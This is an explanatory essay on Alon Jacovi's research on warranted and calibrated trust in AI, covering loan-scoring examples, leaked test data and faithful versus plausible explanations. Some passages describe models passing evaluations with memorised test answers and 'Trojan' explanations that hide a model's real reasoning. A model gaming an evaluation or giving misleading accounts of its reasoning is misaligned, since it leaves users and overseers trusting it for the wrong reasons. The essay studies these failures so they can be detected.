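# Alon Jacovi on warranted trust and calibrated reliance on AI systems

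## Who Alon Jacovi is and how he defines trust in AI

Alon Jacovi is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and on explainable AI, which tries to show people how AI systems reach their outputs. He and several co-authors have argued that people should trust an AI system to do a particular task because it can do it, and distrust it where it can't. They argue that designers should not simply try to win as much trust as possible.

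Jacovi did his doctoral research at Bar-Ilan University with the computer science professor Yoav Goldberg. In many of their joint papers, listed in the ACL Anthology, they examine what an explanation of a model's output has to get right. From 2023 he wrote more about testing language models. Underline, a site for conference talks, lists him as a research scientist at Google. He is the first-listed author of *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a test by Google DeepMind and other Google teams of whether a model's answers stick to a document the user supplies. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (December 2025), Tao, Das and colleagues named him among the designers of a broader Google benchmark.

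Jacovi sets out his views on trust mainly in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which he wrote with Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Goldberg. He describes it on his publications page as meant to be a "foundational definition" of trust in AI.

### Trust as an undefined goal

Papers on explainable AI often give users' trust as a reason for building explanations. Jacovi and colleagues object that these papers seldom define trust between a person and an AI system, or specify how an explanation is supposed to produce it. Without a definition, nobody can check whether a method has reached the goal. More trust also may not be an improvement, since an explanation that makes a loan officer more confident in a credit score that is usually wrong leaves the officer worse off. Jacovi and colleagues therefore count it as a success when an explanation increases distrust in a system that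 cannot do what its user needs.

Researchers still used inconsistent terms a year after the paper appeared. *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (2022) listed "calibrated trust", "appropriate trust", "reliance" and "actual trustworthiness" among the terms used in empirical studies, and called for a common language so that researchers could compare results.

### Building the definition

Jacovi and colleagues start from trust between people. Under a common basic definition, one person trusts another if she expects the other to look after her interests and accepts being vulnerable to what the other may do. They admit in a footnote that many sociologists find this definition too simple, but they take two ideas from it, vulnerability and the purpose that trust serves.

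Their example for vulnerability is a loan officer who uses an AI credit score. If the score is wrong, the applicant may later default. For the officer to be vulnerable in the authors' sense, she must see a default as undesirable, and she must see it as possible though not certain. If either perception is missing, there is no trust. An officer who thinks the score infallible has no risk to accept, and neither has one who doesn't care whether the bank gets its money back. The applicant is vulnerable to the same score in a different way, since an error may mean a refusal or a higher interest rate on a loan that the applicant deserves. (This is also why the authors want user studies of trust to check that participants face a risk at all.)

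The purpose of trust, on this account, is to let the officer anticipate how the system's behaviour will affect her. Jacovi and his co-authors call this a goal of trust, not a sign of it. The officer may trust the score without knowing when it will fail, or she may predict quite accurately that it will reject nearly everyone with a short credit history and still not trust it.

To explain what a trusting person anticipates, Jacovi and his co-authors borrow from two philosophers, Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant. For Hawley, trust needs a commitment from the person trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch and lets you eat what is left. You may come to depend on the leftovers, but you are not trusting your colleague to feed you, because the colleague has promised nothing.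 If the two of you plan to eat together the next day, it starts to look like trust. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, uses the term "contractual trust" for trust that connects two agents and an action, as when Tasha trusts Marvin to lock the door.

Jacovi and colleagues contend that all trust in AI is trust that the system will uphold a contract, meaning any behaviour, stated or implied, that the person expects of it. Being correct is one such contract, and they draw others from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, such as protecting privacy or avoiding unfair bias. A loan officer might trust a model's score to predict defaults but not to treat two groups of applicants alike. A contract also need not match the task for which the developer trained the model. A medical classifier that is no use for classifying may still reveal correlations that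 researchers can investigate. The contract includes the context in which the model is used, because a model can do well on cases that resemble its training data and badly on rare ones.

This is looser than Hawley's and Tallant's accounts, in which the commitment belongs to whoever is trusted. A credit score does not make commitments. Jacovi and colleagues instead place the obligation on the developer and require only that the model be capable of the behaviour.

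Jacovi and his coauthors define trust as follows. A person H trusts an AI model M to uphold a contract C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of upholding C, whatever H believes. Because H's trust may not match M's trustworthiness, they call trust "warranted" only if M's capability caused it.

The definition of distrust parallels that of trust. H distrusts M if H perceives that M is not trustworthy to C and *therefore* does not accept vulnerability to it. An officer who has never heard of the scoring model doesn't distrust it, because she has no belief about it. One of Tallant's cases shows why the "therefore" also matters. Ethel is going on holiday, and two good friends, Alice and Alistair, each offer to water her plants. She picks Alistair because he has been having a hard time and the task would get him out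 of the house. She does not rely on Alice, but she has no doubts about her. Tallant used the case against Hawley's account, which would count Ethel as distrusting Alice. He proposed that refusing to rely on someone is distrust only when it comes from reservations about whether one could rely on them.

Tallant also held that Ethel goes on trusting Alice, because Ethel believes she could rely on Alice if she needed to. It is less clear whether Jacovi and colleagues would agree. Under their definition, a person who trusts must accept vulnerability, and Ethel has not exposed herself to anything Alice might do. Read literally, the definition also seems to exclude the officer who thinks well of the score but happens to work through an application by hand. The paper does not discuss such cases. Requiring only a willingness to be vulnerable would probably cover them, but that would change the definition.

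### A model no better than chance

Jacovi and his co-authors test the idea of a contract on the most familiar one, that the model is correct. They imagine a task with two possible answers and a trained model that is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. They argue that someone could still trust this model to be correct.

Some invented numbers make the argument easier to follow. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications, 500 from people with a salary and 500 from the self-employed, and the model has to predict whether each applicant will repay. It is right about 90% of the salaried applicants and 10% of the self-employed. That makes 450 correct predictions in one group and 50 in the other, or 500 out of 1,000:

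0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

A coin would also get about 500 right, with roughly 250 in each group. An officer who sees only the overall accuracy cannot tell the model from the coin and has no reason to use either. If an explanation of the model's behaviour reveals the pattern, she can follow its predictions for applicants with a salary, expecting to be right nine times in ten, and assess the self-employed herself. Since there are only two answers, she could also reverse the model's predictions for the self-employed and expect to be right nine times in ten. (This last step is not in the paper, but it follows from the numbers.) No explanation of the coin would help her, because its errors have no pattern.

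The model's accuracy has stayed at 50%, but the officer can now anticipate, case by case, whether the model is right. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model's correctness means trusting that the patterns separating its correct cases from its incorrect ones are available to the user, not trusting its general performance. They set aside for now whether the test cases resemble the ones the officer will meet at work. If the test cases don't, the 90% is of little use to her.

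This seems too strong as a general account of trust in correctness. Suppose a model errs on one application in a hundred, with no detectable pattern. The officer cannot tell its good predictions from its bad ones, but most people would still say she can trust it. The broader notion of a contract fits this case better, because she trusts the model to be right about 99 times in 100, and it is. The chance-level example does show that an overall accuracy figure can hide a contract that the model is able to uphold, though such a figure can also hide a broken one. A bank that used the model only for salaried applicants would get good predictions, but it would still have to ask whether it was treating the self-employed fairly.

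### Trust or reliance

Much of this could be described by saying that the officer relies on the score, without using the word "trust", but "reliance" has two senses. The first is acting on a system's output. An officer whose bank orders her to follow the score relies on it in this sense even if she thinks it is worthless. The second, which is common in philosophy, is the attitude people have to a chair or a shelf when they depend on it without supposing that it means them well or has promised them anything. If the shelf falls, they may be disappointed, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed.

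Jacovi and colleagues use "trust" in its philosophical sense because people attribute intentions to AI systems, although the systems are tools. People can therefore feel let down by an AI system in a way that they do not by a stool. The definition of AI in their work reflects this, covering any automation to which the user attributes intent. An odd consequence is that two officers can use the same score and only one of them trusts it. If the other thinks of it as a formula in a spreadsheet, she only relies on it. Jacovi and colleagues state outright that the systems themselves have no intentions.

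Two philosophers had argued in 2020 that nobody can properly trust a machine. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) compares a thief who counts on a homeowner to leave for work at nine with a patient who counts on his doctor of fifteen years to relieve his pain. Both rely on someone's behaviour, but only the patient trusts. Hatherley considers several explanations. On some, the person who trusts must believe that the other has goodwill or takes their interests to heart, and an AI system has no motives. On another, trust places an obligation on whoever receives it, and it makes no sense to blame a diagnostic system for a fatal error. Hatherley prefers the term "reliable AI".

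Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion by examining the components of trust. Ryan grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it. This is enough for trust on the rational account, which defines trust as a prediction that the other party will do as expected. Ryan thinks this is only reliance, and gives the example of an employer who treats women decently for fear of legal sanctions. His female staff can predict his behaviour, but they do not trust him. Ryan also answers the argument from psychology. People treat machines as if they had intentions, which shows an inclination to trust them but does not make that trust appropriate. Talk of trustworthy AI may encourage this mistake, and it can shift responsibility away from the companies that build the systems.

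Other philosophers disagree. *Trustworthy AI* (2024), a reply to critics, points out that people ordinarily say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck. Anyone who holds that trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and that machines cannot betray, has to explain why so many people are mistaken when they talk this way. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) summarises the view of Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, who ground trustworthiness in obligations that come from a system's function, including the function its designers gave it. Such obligations are fairly close to a contract and require no goodwill.

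Ryan and Hatherley seem to have the better argument about whether "trust" is the right word for AI, since Jacovi and colleagues base their case on what people attribute to AI rather than on anything the systems have. But conceding the word changes little in their account. Their formal definition requires a perceived capability, a contract and an accepted risk, and Ryan allows that people can have all of these with a machine. Jacovi and colleagues discuss betrayal, but it is not part of the definition. If "reliance" replaced "trust" throughout, the loan officer would still have to find out which applications the model gets right, and her confidence could still exceed what the model is able to do.

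The two sides differ less over responsibility than one might expect, since Jacovi and colleagues already assign the obligation behind a contract to the developer. They also treat trust in the developer as trust between people, separate from trust in the model. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) would merge the two, because it treats trusting an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. The distinction is useful to the loan officer because she may have good reason to think the vendor is honest even though the model is wrong about nine in ten of her self-employed applicants.

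## What makes trust warranted

Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust causally. A person's trust in a model to uphold a contract is warranted if the model's trustworthiness to that contract causes the trust. This holds if it is theoretically possible to change the person's trust by manipulating the model's capability to uphold the contract. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted. For example, a loan officer's trust in a scoring model is warranted if she trusts it because it predicts defaults well. If she trusts it because she liked the vendor's logo, her trust is unwarranted even if the model predicts well.

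The manipulation can be hypothetical, because the definition uses an "interventionist" idea of cause, in which one thing causes another if changing the first while leaving everything else alone would change the second. If an engineer secretly made the scoring model worse, an officer who keeps track of how many of her approved loans go bad would come to trust it less, so her trust was warranted. Her trust was unwarranted if she would carry on as before.

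### A polished interface

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate unwarranted trust with a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. Well-funded developers can pay for good designers and engineers, so attractive interfaces and accurate models tend to go together. But the interface does not make the model accurate, and this user would trust a worse model just as much if it had the same interface. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) cites a survey of 2,500 people in which "design look" was the cue participants mentioned most often when judging whether to trust a website.

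Jacovi and colleagues give a real example, citing a study in which, they write, an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. In *ClinicalVis* (2018), Ghassemi, Pushkarna and colleagues showed 14 clinicians the records of intensive-care patients, eight in a new visual display and eight in an imitation of commercial record software. The clinicians had two minutes per patient, or longer if they asked, to decide whether staff should prepare a ventilator, a drug to regulate blood flow, both or neither. They rated their confidence from −2 to 2. Average confidence was significantly higher with the new display (1.18 against 1.06), but accuracy was not significantly different (63.3% against 62.5%).

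The study by Ghassemi and colleagues supports the example less well than the citation suggests. It compared two ways of displaying a patient record, neither of which included an AI prediction, and clinicians rated their confidence in their own decisions, not in a tool. Some of the extra confidence may also have been justified. For patients who would need the drug, both confidence and accuracy rose, with accuracy going from 50% to about 69%. For patients who would need neither treatment, confidence rose but accuracy fell from about 72% to 68%. These subgroup figures are only suggestive because so few clinicians took part.

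### Unwarranted trust that nobody betrays

Whether a model is trustworthy and whether trust in it is warranted are separate questions, although one of the four combinations is impossible.

| | The model can uphold the contract | The model cannot uphold it |
|---|---|---|
| **Its capability causes the trust** | Warranted trust | Impossible, since there is no capability to cause the trust |
| **Something else causes the trust** | Unwarranted trust, which the model does not betray | Unwarranted trust, which the model may betray |

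The officer who liked the logo belongs in the lower left. Her model works, so Jacovi and colleagues accept that her trust "will not be betrayed", but they still call it unwarranted. Her trust is correct only by luck, since she would also trust a worse version if the vendor shipped it under the same logo.

According to Jacovi and colleagues, sociologists usually judge trust between people by its outcome, so trust was justified if the other person did not betray it. One reason is that people can fail through bad luck. A friend who was able and willing to help may be kept away by a cold, and it is hard to say whether that makes the friend untrustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues think they can apply a stricter, causal standard to AI because a model has no intentions and its capabilities are well-defined. The claim about capabilities is easier to accept for a credit-scoring model than for a general-purpose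 chatbot.

Tim Miller, one of the co-authors, left out the lower-left case when he simplified the scheme in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022). His table has "trusted" and "distrusted" down the side and "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy" along the top, so any trust in a trustworthy model counts as warranted. Yet in the text beside the table, he repeats that trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and that a coincidence is not enough.

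### Misuse, disuse and useful distrust

People tend to misuse a system when their trust exceeds what it can do. When they trust a useful system too little, they leave it unused, which researchers call disuse. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of earlier research, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

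Distrust can therefore do harm, but Jacovi and colleagues argue that it is desirable when it comes from a model's inability to uphold a contract. A model that can uphold every relevant contract may be too difficult to build, and warranted distrust lets people use an imperfect one. The scoring model, for example, did well only on salaried applicants. An officer who trusts it for everyone will misuse it, and one who rejects it altogether will lose its good predictions. An officer who distrusts it only for the self-employed, because it fails there, can keep using it for everyone else.

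Distrust can also be unwarranted, even when the model is poor. An officer who rejects a bad model because its interface looks dated has made the right choice, but she would also reject a good model with the same interface. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, propose that researchers evaluate distrust as well as trust, since a healthy amount of distrust could reduce both overtrust and disuse.

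### Warrant and calibration

Jacovi and colleagues use "warranted" to mean the same as "calibrated", an older term they take from Lee and See. Later researchers have followed them. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) use the two words interchangeably in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 studies. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes warranted trust as trust calibrated with trustworthiness.

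Warranted trust and calibrated trust are different, however. For Lee and See, a person's trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Suppose officer A expects every scoring model to be right 80% of the time, whatever she learns about it, and the bank gives her one that is. Her trust is calibrated but unwarranted, because it doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. Officer B's trust is warranted because she watches results closely, but it is miscalibrated because she always overestimates the model's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

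| Share of cases the model gets right | Officer A expects | Officer B expects |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 75% |
| 70% | 80% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 95% |

Officer B's trust is never calibrated, yet it responds to every change in the model, so it meets the causal test. The contrast can be put in symbols, which neither paper uses. Let *t*(*c*) be the share of correct answers that a person would expect from a model whose real share is *c*, and let *c*₀ be the real share for the model in front of her. Then:

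Calibrated: *t*(*c*₀) = *c*₀

Warranted: *t*(*c*) ≠ *t*(*c*₀) for at least one other value of *c*

The first condition concerns a single point, while the second concerns what would happen at other points. Lee and See use a separate term, "resolution", for how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Officer A's trust has no resolution, and officer B's has a great deal. Warrant is closer to resolution than to calibration.

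Someone whose trust was calibrated for models of every quality would also need good resolution, which brings calibrated trust closer to warranted trust. Even then, trust could be calibrated without being warranted. If the best models in a market always had the best interfaces, an officer who judged only by the interface could be calibrated across the whole market, but her trust would still fail the causal test for each model.

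### Trust from the model's reasoning

Jacovi and colleagues divide the causes of warranted trust into two kinds. They illustrate the first, intrinsic trust, with a doctor who cites respectable studies to justify a claim. The patient does not need to understand the studies, only to know that they are respectable and agree with the claim.

To gain intrinsic trust in a model, a user must understand how it really reasons, and this reasoning must match her prior views about what good reasoning on the task looks like. Making the model simple helps only with the first condition. A layperson can follow a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions, but if the tree diagnoses a rare disease, she may not know whether any of the steps is sensible. The user's prior views can be modest. She may know only that the number of commas in a text should not affect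 how a model classifies it, and seeing that the model ignores commas would then give her some reason to trust it.

Jacovi and colleagues also write that a model is more trustworthy when its reasoning matches the user's views. Taken literally, this conflicts with their own definition of trustworthiness as a capability that does not depend on what anyone believes. A loan officer might believe that people with tidy handwriting repay their loans, but a model that reasoned the same way would be no better at predicting defaults. Jacovi and colleagues partly address this by counting a view as relevant only if it helps uphold the contract. The user's idea of good reasoning therefore has to be correct, or at least helpful, and an explanation of the model cannot ensure that.

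### Trust from the model's behaviour

The second kind, extrinsic trust, comes from observing the model's behavior, much as a patient might trust a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses or who graduated from a school known for examining its students rigorously. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation. Both the model and the evaluation have to be trustworthy. Ideally, a model could pass the evaluation only if it were able to uphold the contract.

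They discuss three sources of such evidence. The first is expert opinion. A specialist with no stake in the loans might inspect a scoring model and tell the officer that it is sound. The specialist judges the model as a teacher marks a student's work, with no need to trust it. Whether the officer should believe the specialist is a question about trust between people.

Data from actual use shows how the model performs on the cases that matter, but conditions may change and nobody can choose which cases come up. The correct answers may also be unavailable. A bank, for example, may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

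Test sets, which are collections of cases with known answers, have the opposite strengths. They are usually an imperfect copy of real use, but a tester can design one for a particular contract. To check for racial discrimination, the tester could compare the model's performance on two large groups of people of different races. Jacovi and colleagues list three assumptions behind using data in this way:

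1. The data accurately represents what it is supposed to, with correct answers and a representative mix of cases.
2. The world has not changed much since someone collected it.
3. The measure represents the contract, so that a model passes if it can uphold the contract and fails if it can't.

A bank would violate the first if its records confused late payments with defaults, and a recession could undermine the second. The third is especially hard to meet when testing for fairness. A tester might measure whether two groups have equal approval rates or whether the model makes errors equally often for both. Each measure captures a different part of what people mean by fairness, and a model generally cannot satisfy them all at once.

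### Leaked test data

An evaluation can fail without anyone cheating if a language model has already seen the test questions. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, a later paper by Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), describes two ways this can happen. Developers train these models on text collected automatically from the internet, which may include published test sets. Researchers may also send test questions to a company's model over the internet, and the company may keep them to train later versions. OpenAI found BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, too compromised to use for GPT-4.

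The answers to a test can leak even when the test itself does not. If a test asks whether a product review is favourable, the star rating may be next to the original review online. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues recommend that researchers avoid test data that appears online with its solution, encrypt test sets before publishing them, and refuse to test a company's model until the company offers a way to keep the questions out of training. Researchers can publish the password next to the encrypted file, because the aim is to stop automatic collection by developers who would rather have clean tests. Encryption would not stop a developer who wanted to cheat. Leaks were still a problem three years later, when *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classified them by the safeguard they defeat.

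The 2023 paper is about the reliability of evaluation. It does not discuss users' trust or cite the 2021 paper, so the connection is an inference. The inference is fairly direct because a leak lets a model pass with memorized answers, which breaks the third assumption.

Suppose 400 questions in a test of 1,000 have leaked, and a model that gets 70% of new questions right remembers the answers to all 400. It scores 400 + 0.7 × 600 = 820, or 82%. An officer who relies on that score will overestimate the model by 12 points. If the model could answer only half of the new questions, it would score 70%, and she would trust it less. Her trust therefore depends on the model's capability and passes the causal test, even though the evaluation is not trustworthy. The score and her trust would stay the same regardless of the model's capability only if every question had leaked.

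### Is the definition too weak?

The leaked test exposes a weakness in the definition, which requires that trust could change but doesn't specify how much or in which direction. Consider an officer who is a poor judge of applicants and who trusts a model when it agrees with her. If an engineer improves the model, it will disagree with her more often and she will trust it less. Her trust depends on the model's capability, but in the wrong direction. Liao and Sundar cite a study in which people did judge a model this way, taking its agreement with their own judgement as a sign that it was good.

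Jacovi and colleagues offer a partial remedy in their discussion of experiments, where they propose that the size of a change in trust indicates the level of warranted trust. Size alone is not enough, since an officer who abandons a model when its accuracy slips from 90% to 89% has changed her trust a great deal in response to a small drop. Miller also considers direction, and says a good explanation should lower trust if the model is worse than the user first believed. Liao and Sundar look for changes in trust that are consistent with changes in trustworthiness, and treat the match as a matter of degree.

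A better definition would probably require that a model's capability cause people's trust, and that this trust rise and fall with capability by a similar amount. People's trust often doesn't meet this standard. Wischnewski and colleagues found that users generally notice differences in reliability but respond unevenly when it changes. In one study, people rated a system that had dropped from perfect to 80% reliability as less reliable than one that had been at 80% throughout. When reliability improved, their ratings did not rise as much as reliability did.

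The definition also does not specify when the manipulation happens. Suppose the officer trusts a model because it did well in an honest test in January. She would have trusted it less if it had been worse then, but if the vendor releases an update in March that makes it worse and nobody repeats the test, her trust will not change. Her trust was arguably warranted in January and less so after the update, but Jacovi and colleagues do not discuss such cases.

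### All or nothing

The definition makes warrant all or nothing, whereas trust comes in degrees. Jacovi and colleagues consider a related objection from the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who trusts his word processor with simple documents but expects it to crash on long ones with many images. Hoffman concludes that trust is not a single state or even a point on a scale. Jacovi and colleagues reply that he has described several contracts, each its own dimension. His trust in the program to handle short documents can be simply warranted or unwarranted, but his trust in the program as a whole cannot.

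This deals with Hoffman's example, but not with different degrees of trust within one contract. An officer may be fairly sure or almost certain that a model will predict defaults correctly, and Miller suggests that a probability might represent trust better than a yes or no. One could keep the yes-or-no form by dividing the contract further, into being right at least 80% of the time, at least 90% and so on, and asking about each, but a graded measure would be simpler.

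### Trusting the developer

Jacovi and colleagues do not apply their definition of warrant to trust in a model that comes from trust in its developer, because they class this as trust between people. Their example is people who face discrimination and have more reason to trust tools built by teams that represent them. Yet they accept a doctor's prestigious training as a source of extrinsic trust, and they list "authority" among the extrinsic causes of trust in AI.

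The two positions are compatible if the school's prestige matters only because of its exams. A student who could not diagnose patients would have failed, so the degree is evidence of this doctor's ability. A developer's good intentions are not evidence of a model's ability, because well-meaning people can build a bad model. But some developers test their models rigorously and withhold the ones that fail. A bank that trusts such a developer's name is relying on an evaluation, much as the patient is, and its trust would depend on the model's capability. Liao and Sundar similarly set aside trust in the company but count audits and certification as supporting evidence about the model.

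Wischnewski and colleagues are stricter, and hold that trust based on a system's reputation is unwarranted because reputation does not affect how reliable the system is. This reverses the direction of dependence in the causal definition, which requires the reputation to depend on the system's reliability, as a doctor's record depends on the doctor's skill. A reputation that comes from advertising does not meet this requirement.

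## How explanations can raise trust that is not warranted

Jacovi and colleagues revise the usual claim that explanations should increase trust. They argue that an explanation should make a system more trustworthy, raise people's trust in a system that is already trustworthy, or raise their distrust of one that isn't. In each case, the researcher has to state the contract, meaning what the system is being trusted to do, because an explanation that helps a loan officer judge whether a score is correct may not help her judge whether it is fair to applicants.

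Jacovi and colleagues hold that an explanation can make a system more trustworthy without changing the model. They have in mind cases like the chance-level scoring model, which became useful once an explanation revealed the pattern in its errors, and they count this as a new capability. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, object that the algorithm is no more accurate than before and that only the officer's use of it has improved. If trustworthiness is the model's own capability, Ferrario and Loi seem to be right. Their objection does not affect the aims of raising trust and distrust, but an explanation can achieve those only if it gives people a correct idea of the model.

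### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. For example, a developer can train a second model on explanations written by people and use it to write a sentence justifying each of the original model's predictions. These sentences will probably sound sensible because they imitate sensible human explanations, but nothing ensures that they describe how the original model reached its predictions.

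Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that she takes to be the model's real reasoning. Because her decision has legal consequences, they think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Suppose the model relies mostly on the defendant's postcode, but the explanation cites earlier convictions. An obviously silly explanation would make the judge suspicious, and with no explanation she would keep whatever doubts she had. The plausible one gives her a reason to follow the prediction and leads the defence lawyer to challenge the role of the convictions instead of the postcode. If the explanation would have cited convictions regardless of how the model worked, any trust it produces is also unwarranted as the later paper defines it.

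Researchers have to compare an explanation with the model's behaviour rather than ask people whether it looks right, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would not need it. They can delete the words that a heat map marks as most important and see whether the prediction changes. They can also take two models that always give the same predictions and call a method unfaithful if it explains them differently. This second test assumes that models with the same outputs reason in the same way, which is doubtful, since a calculator and a long enough table of stored sums give the same answers in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption among those the field relies on and leave the question of its validity for later.

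Such tests nearly always show that a method is unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two are bound to diverge on some inputs, and a researcher who keeps looking will find one. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather measure how faithful a method is, either for a particular model and task or for a particular kind of input, so that people can say when it is faithful enough to use. Measuring it by kind of input would help the judge more, because if she knows only that a method is accurate nine times in ten, she cannot tell whether it is accurate for this defendant.

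### Trojan explanations

An explanation can meet the usual standard of faithfulness and still mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg show this in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) for language models built in two parts. A selector highlights some of the words in a text, and a predictor, which receives only those words, gives the answer. For a text *x*:

*h* = selector(*x*)

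answer = predictor(*h* ⊙ *x*)

Here *h* is a row of ones and zeros that keeps or hides each word, and *h* ⊙ *x* is the text with the hidden words blanked out. Researchers had accepted these highlights as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input.

The trouble is that the pattern of highlighting can carry the answer by itself. In what Jacovi and Goldberg call a Trojan explanation, the model might classify a film review like this:

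1. The selector processes the whole review and computes that it is positive.
2. It highlights some words near the beginning, whatever they are. Had the review been negative, it would have highlighted words near the end.
3. The predictor detects where the highlights are and outputs "positive", without using the words.

Such a code can arise without anyone designing it, because training rewards correct answers and does not penalize a selector and a predictor for reaching them this way. The user, meanwhile, assumes the highlighted words mattered because of their meaning.

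To test whether this was possible in real models, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from the highlighting pattern *h* alone, without the words. For one model on IMDB film reviews, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. For the same model, it was right 41.4% of the time on news topics, against 25% by chance, but did almost exactly as well as chance on a task about clinical trials. In another experiment, they predicted decisions from counts of commas, dashes, capital letters and similar features. On IMDB, these predictions were right 57.8% of the time using counts from the highlighted text and 51.2% using counts from the full reviews.

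Jacovi and Goldberg say the result from the pattern shows only that nothing guarantees the predictor ignored this signal, not that the predictor used it. If reviewers tend to put praise and complaints in different places, the positions of honest highlights would also reveal the answer.

A Trojan explanation often looks like nonsense, which makes people suspicious. Another of their examples is more likely to produce unwarranted trust. An invented review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was "only disappointed" that it was so short. The model wrongly classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and would have classified it as positive if the film had been about Hawaii. But its developers trained the selector to imitate highlights made by people. People would not cite a country as a reason to dislike a film, so the selector highlights "disappointed".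 The user therefore sees an understandable mistake and doesn't notice the model's prejudice.

More convincing highlights would not help, since "disappointed" is already convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users want to understand a decision, not be persuaded of it, and they regard pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem. They ask for explanations that are faithful and also work the way people assume they do. Their proposed method reverses the order of the steps. The predictor first decides from the full text, the selector then picks out some words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. People can then read the highlights as evidence for a decision already made.

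This rules out the hidden code, because the selector no longer influences the decision. But it might not expose the prejudice. A predictor that called the review negative because of "Iran" would probably also call the single word "disappointed" negative, so that highlight would pass the check. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlights need not include everything the predictor used, but a user who forgets this could still trust the model for the wrong reason.

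### What people see in a heat map

Readers can misinterpret even an accurate explanation. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people sentences with the words shaded in red, using deeper red for words that had mattered more to the model. The researchers then asked them to rate how important one selected word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. If people relied only on the shading, nothing else about the word should affect their ratings.

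| Experiment | Participants | Ratings | Source of the shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reviews, judging sentiment | 50 | 7,500 | Random scores |
| German sentences, checking facts | 25 | 3,750 | Random scores |
| English reviews, judging sentiment | 60 | 9,000 | Integrated gradients |

Random scores were suitable because the question was how people read the shading, regardless of what produced it. One experiment used integrated gradients, a common method for calculating how much each word contributed to a prediction. Each participant in that experiment saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading and 50 in each of two alternative displays.

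The shading affected ratings by far the most, so people did mostly read it. But word length also affected ratings in all three experiments. In the first experiment, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the rise came from the larger patch of colour behind a longer word. Other distortions appeared in only one or two experiments. In the first experiment, people gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, apparently because they would have relied on those words themselves. One participant saw a full stop shaded red, could not think why it would matter, and gave it a 3.

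That participant's answer is relevant to intrinsic trust because people should trust a model less when they see that it relies on full stops. If they discount the shading because it makes no sense to them, they will think the model is more reasonable than it is. This is an inference, because Schuff and colleagues measured perceived importance rather than trust, and participants did not have to decide whether to follow the model.

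One of the alternative displays replaced the shading with a bar for each word, drawn in a separate area, which removed the effect of word length. The other kept the shading but adjusted it to cancel the human errors predicted by a statistical model. This removed a drift in ratings over the session but introduced a new distortion by word length, about as bad as the old one. Most of the other effects remained under both displays.

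In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found the word-length effect again with sentences from Wikipedia. They also found that the shading of one word changed how important people rated the word beside it. With random scores, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, since the two form a phrase, while a dark but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. The pattern was different with scores calculated from a real model. They describe their study as a proof that such effects exist, and advise designers to check for them in their own setting.

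### Explanations that survive new observations

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) judge an explanation by what the user takes from it. They consider it successful if it gives her a coherent mental model, meaning that new observations do not contradict her idea of why the system behaves as it does.

The "folk concepts" of the title are the everyday ideas people use to make sense of behaviour. The paper illustrates them with a self-driving car that drives at 50 km/h in a 20 km/h zone, hits a hidden bump and crashes into a wall. People will want to know how the car represented the situation (it registered a 50 km/h sign) and what caused that (debris on the camera). The bump is an external cause, because it contributed to the crash without affecting how the car read the sign. In the contrast case, the camera is clean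 and the car would have read the sign correctly.

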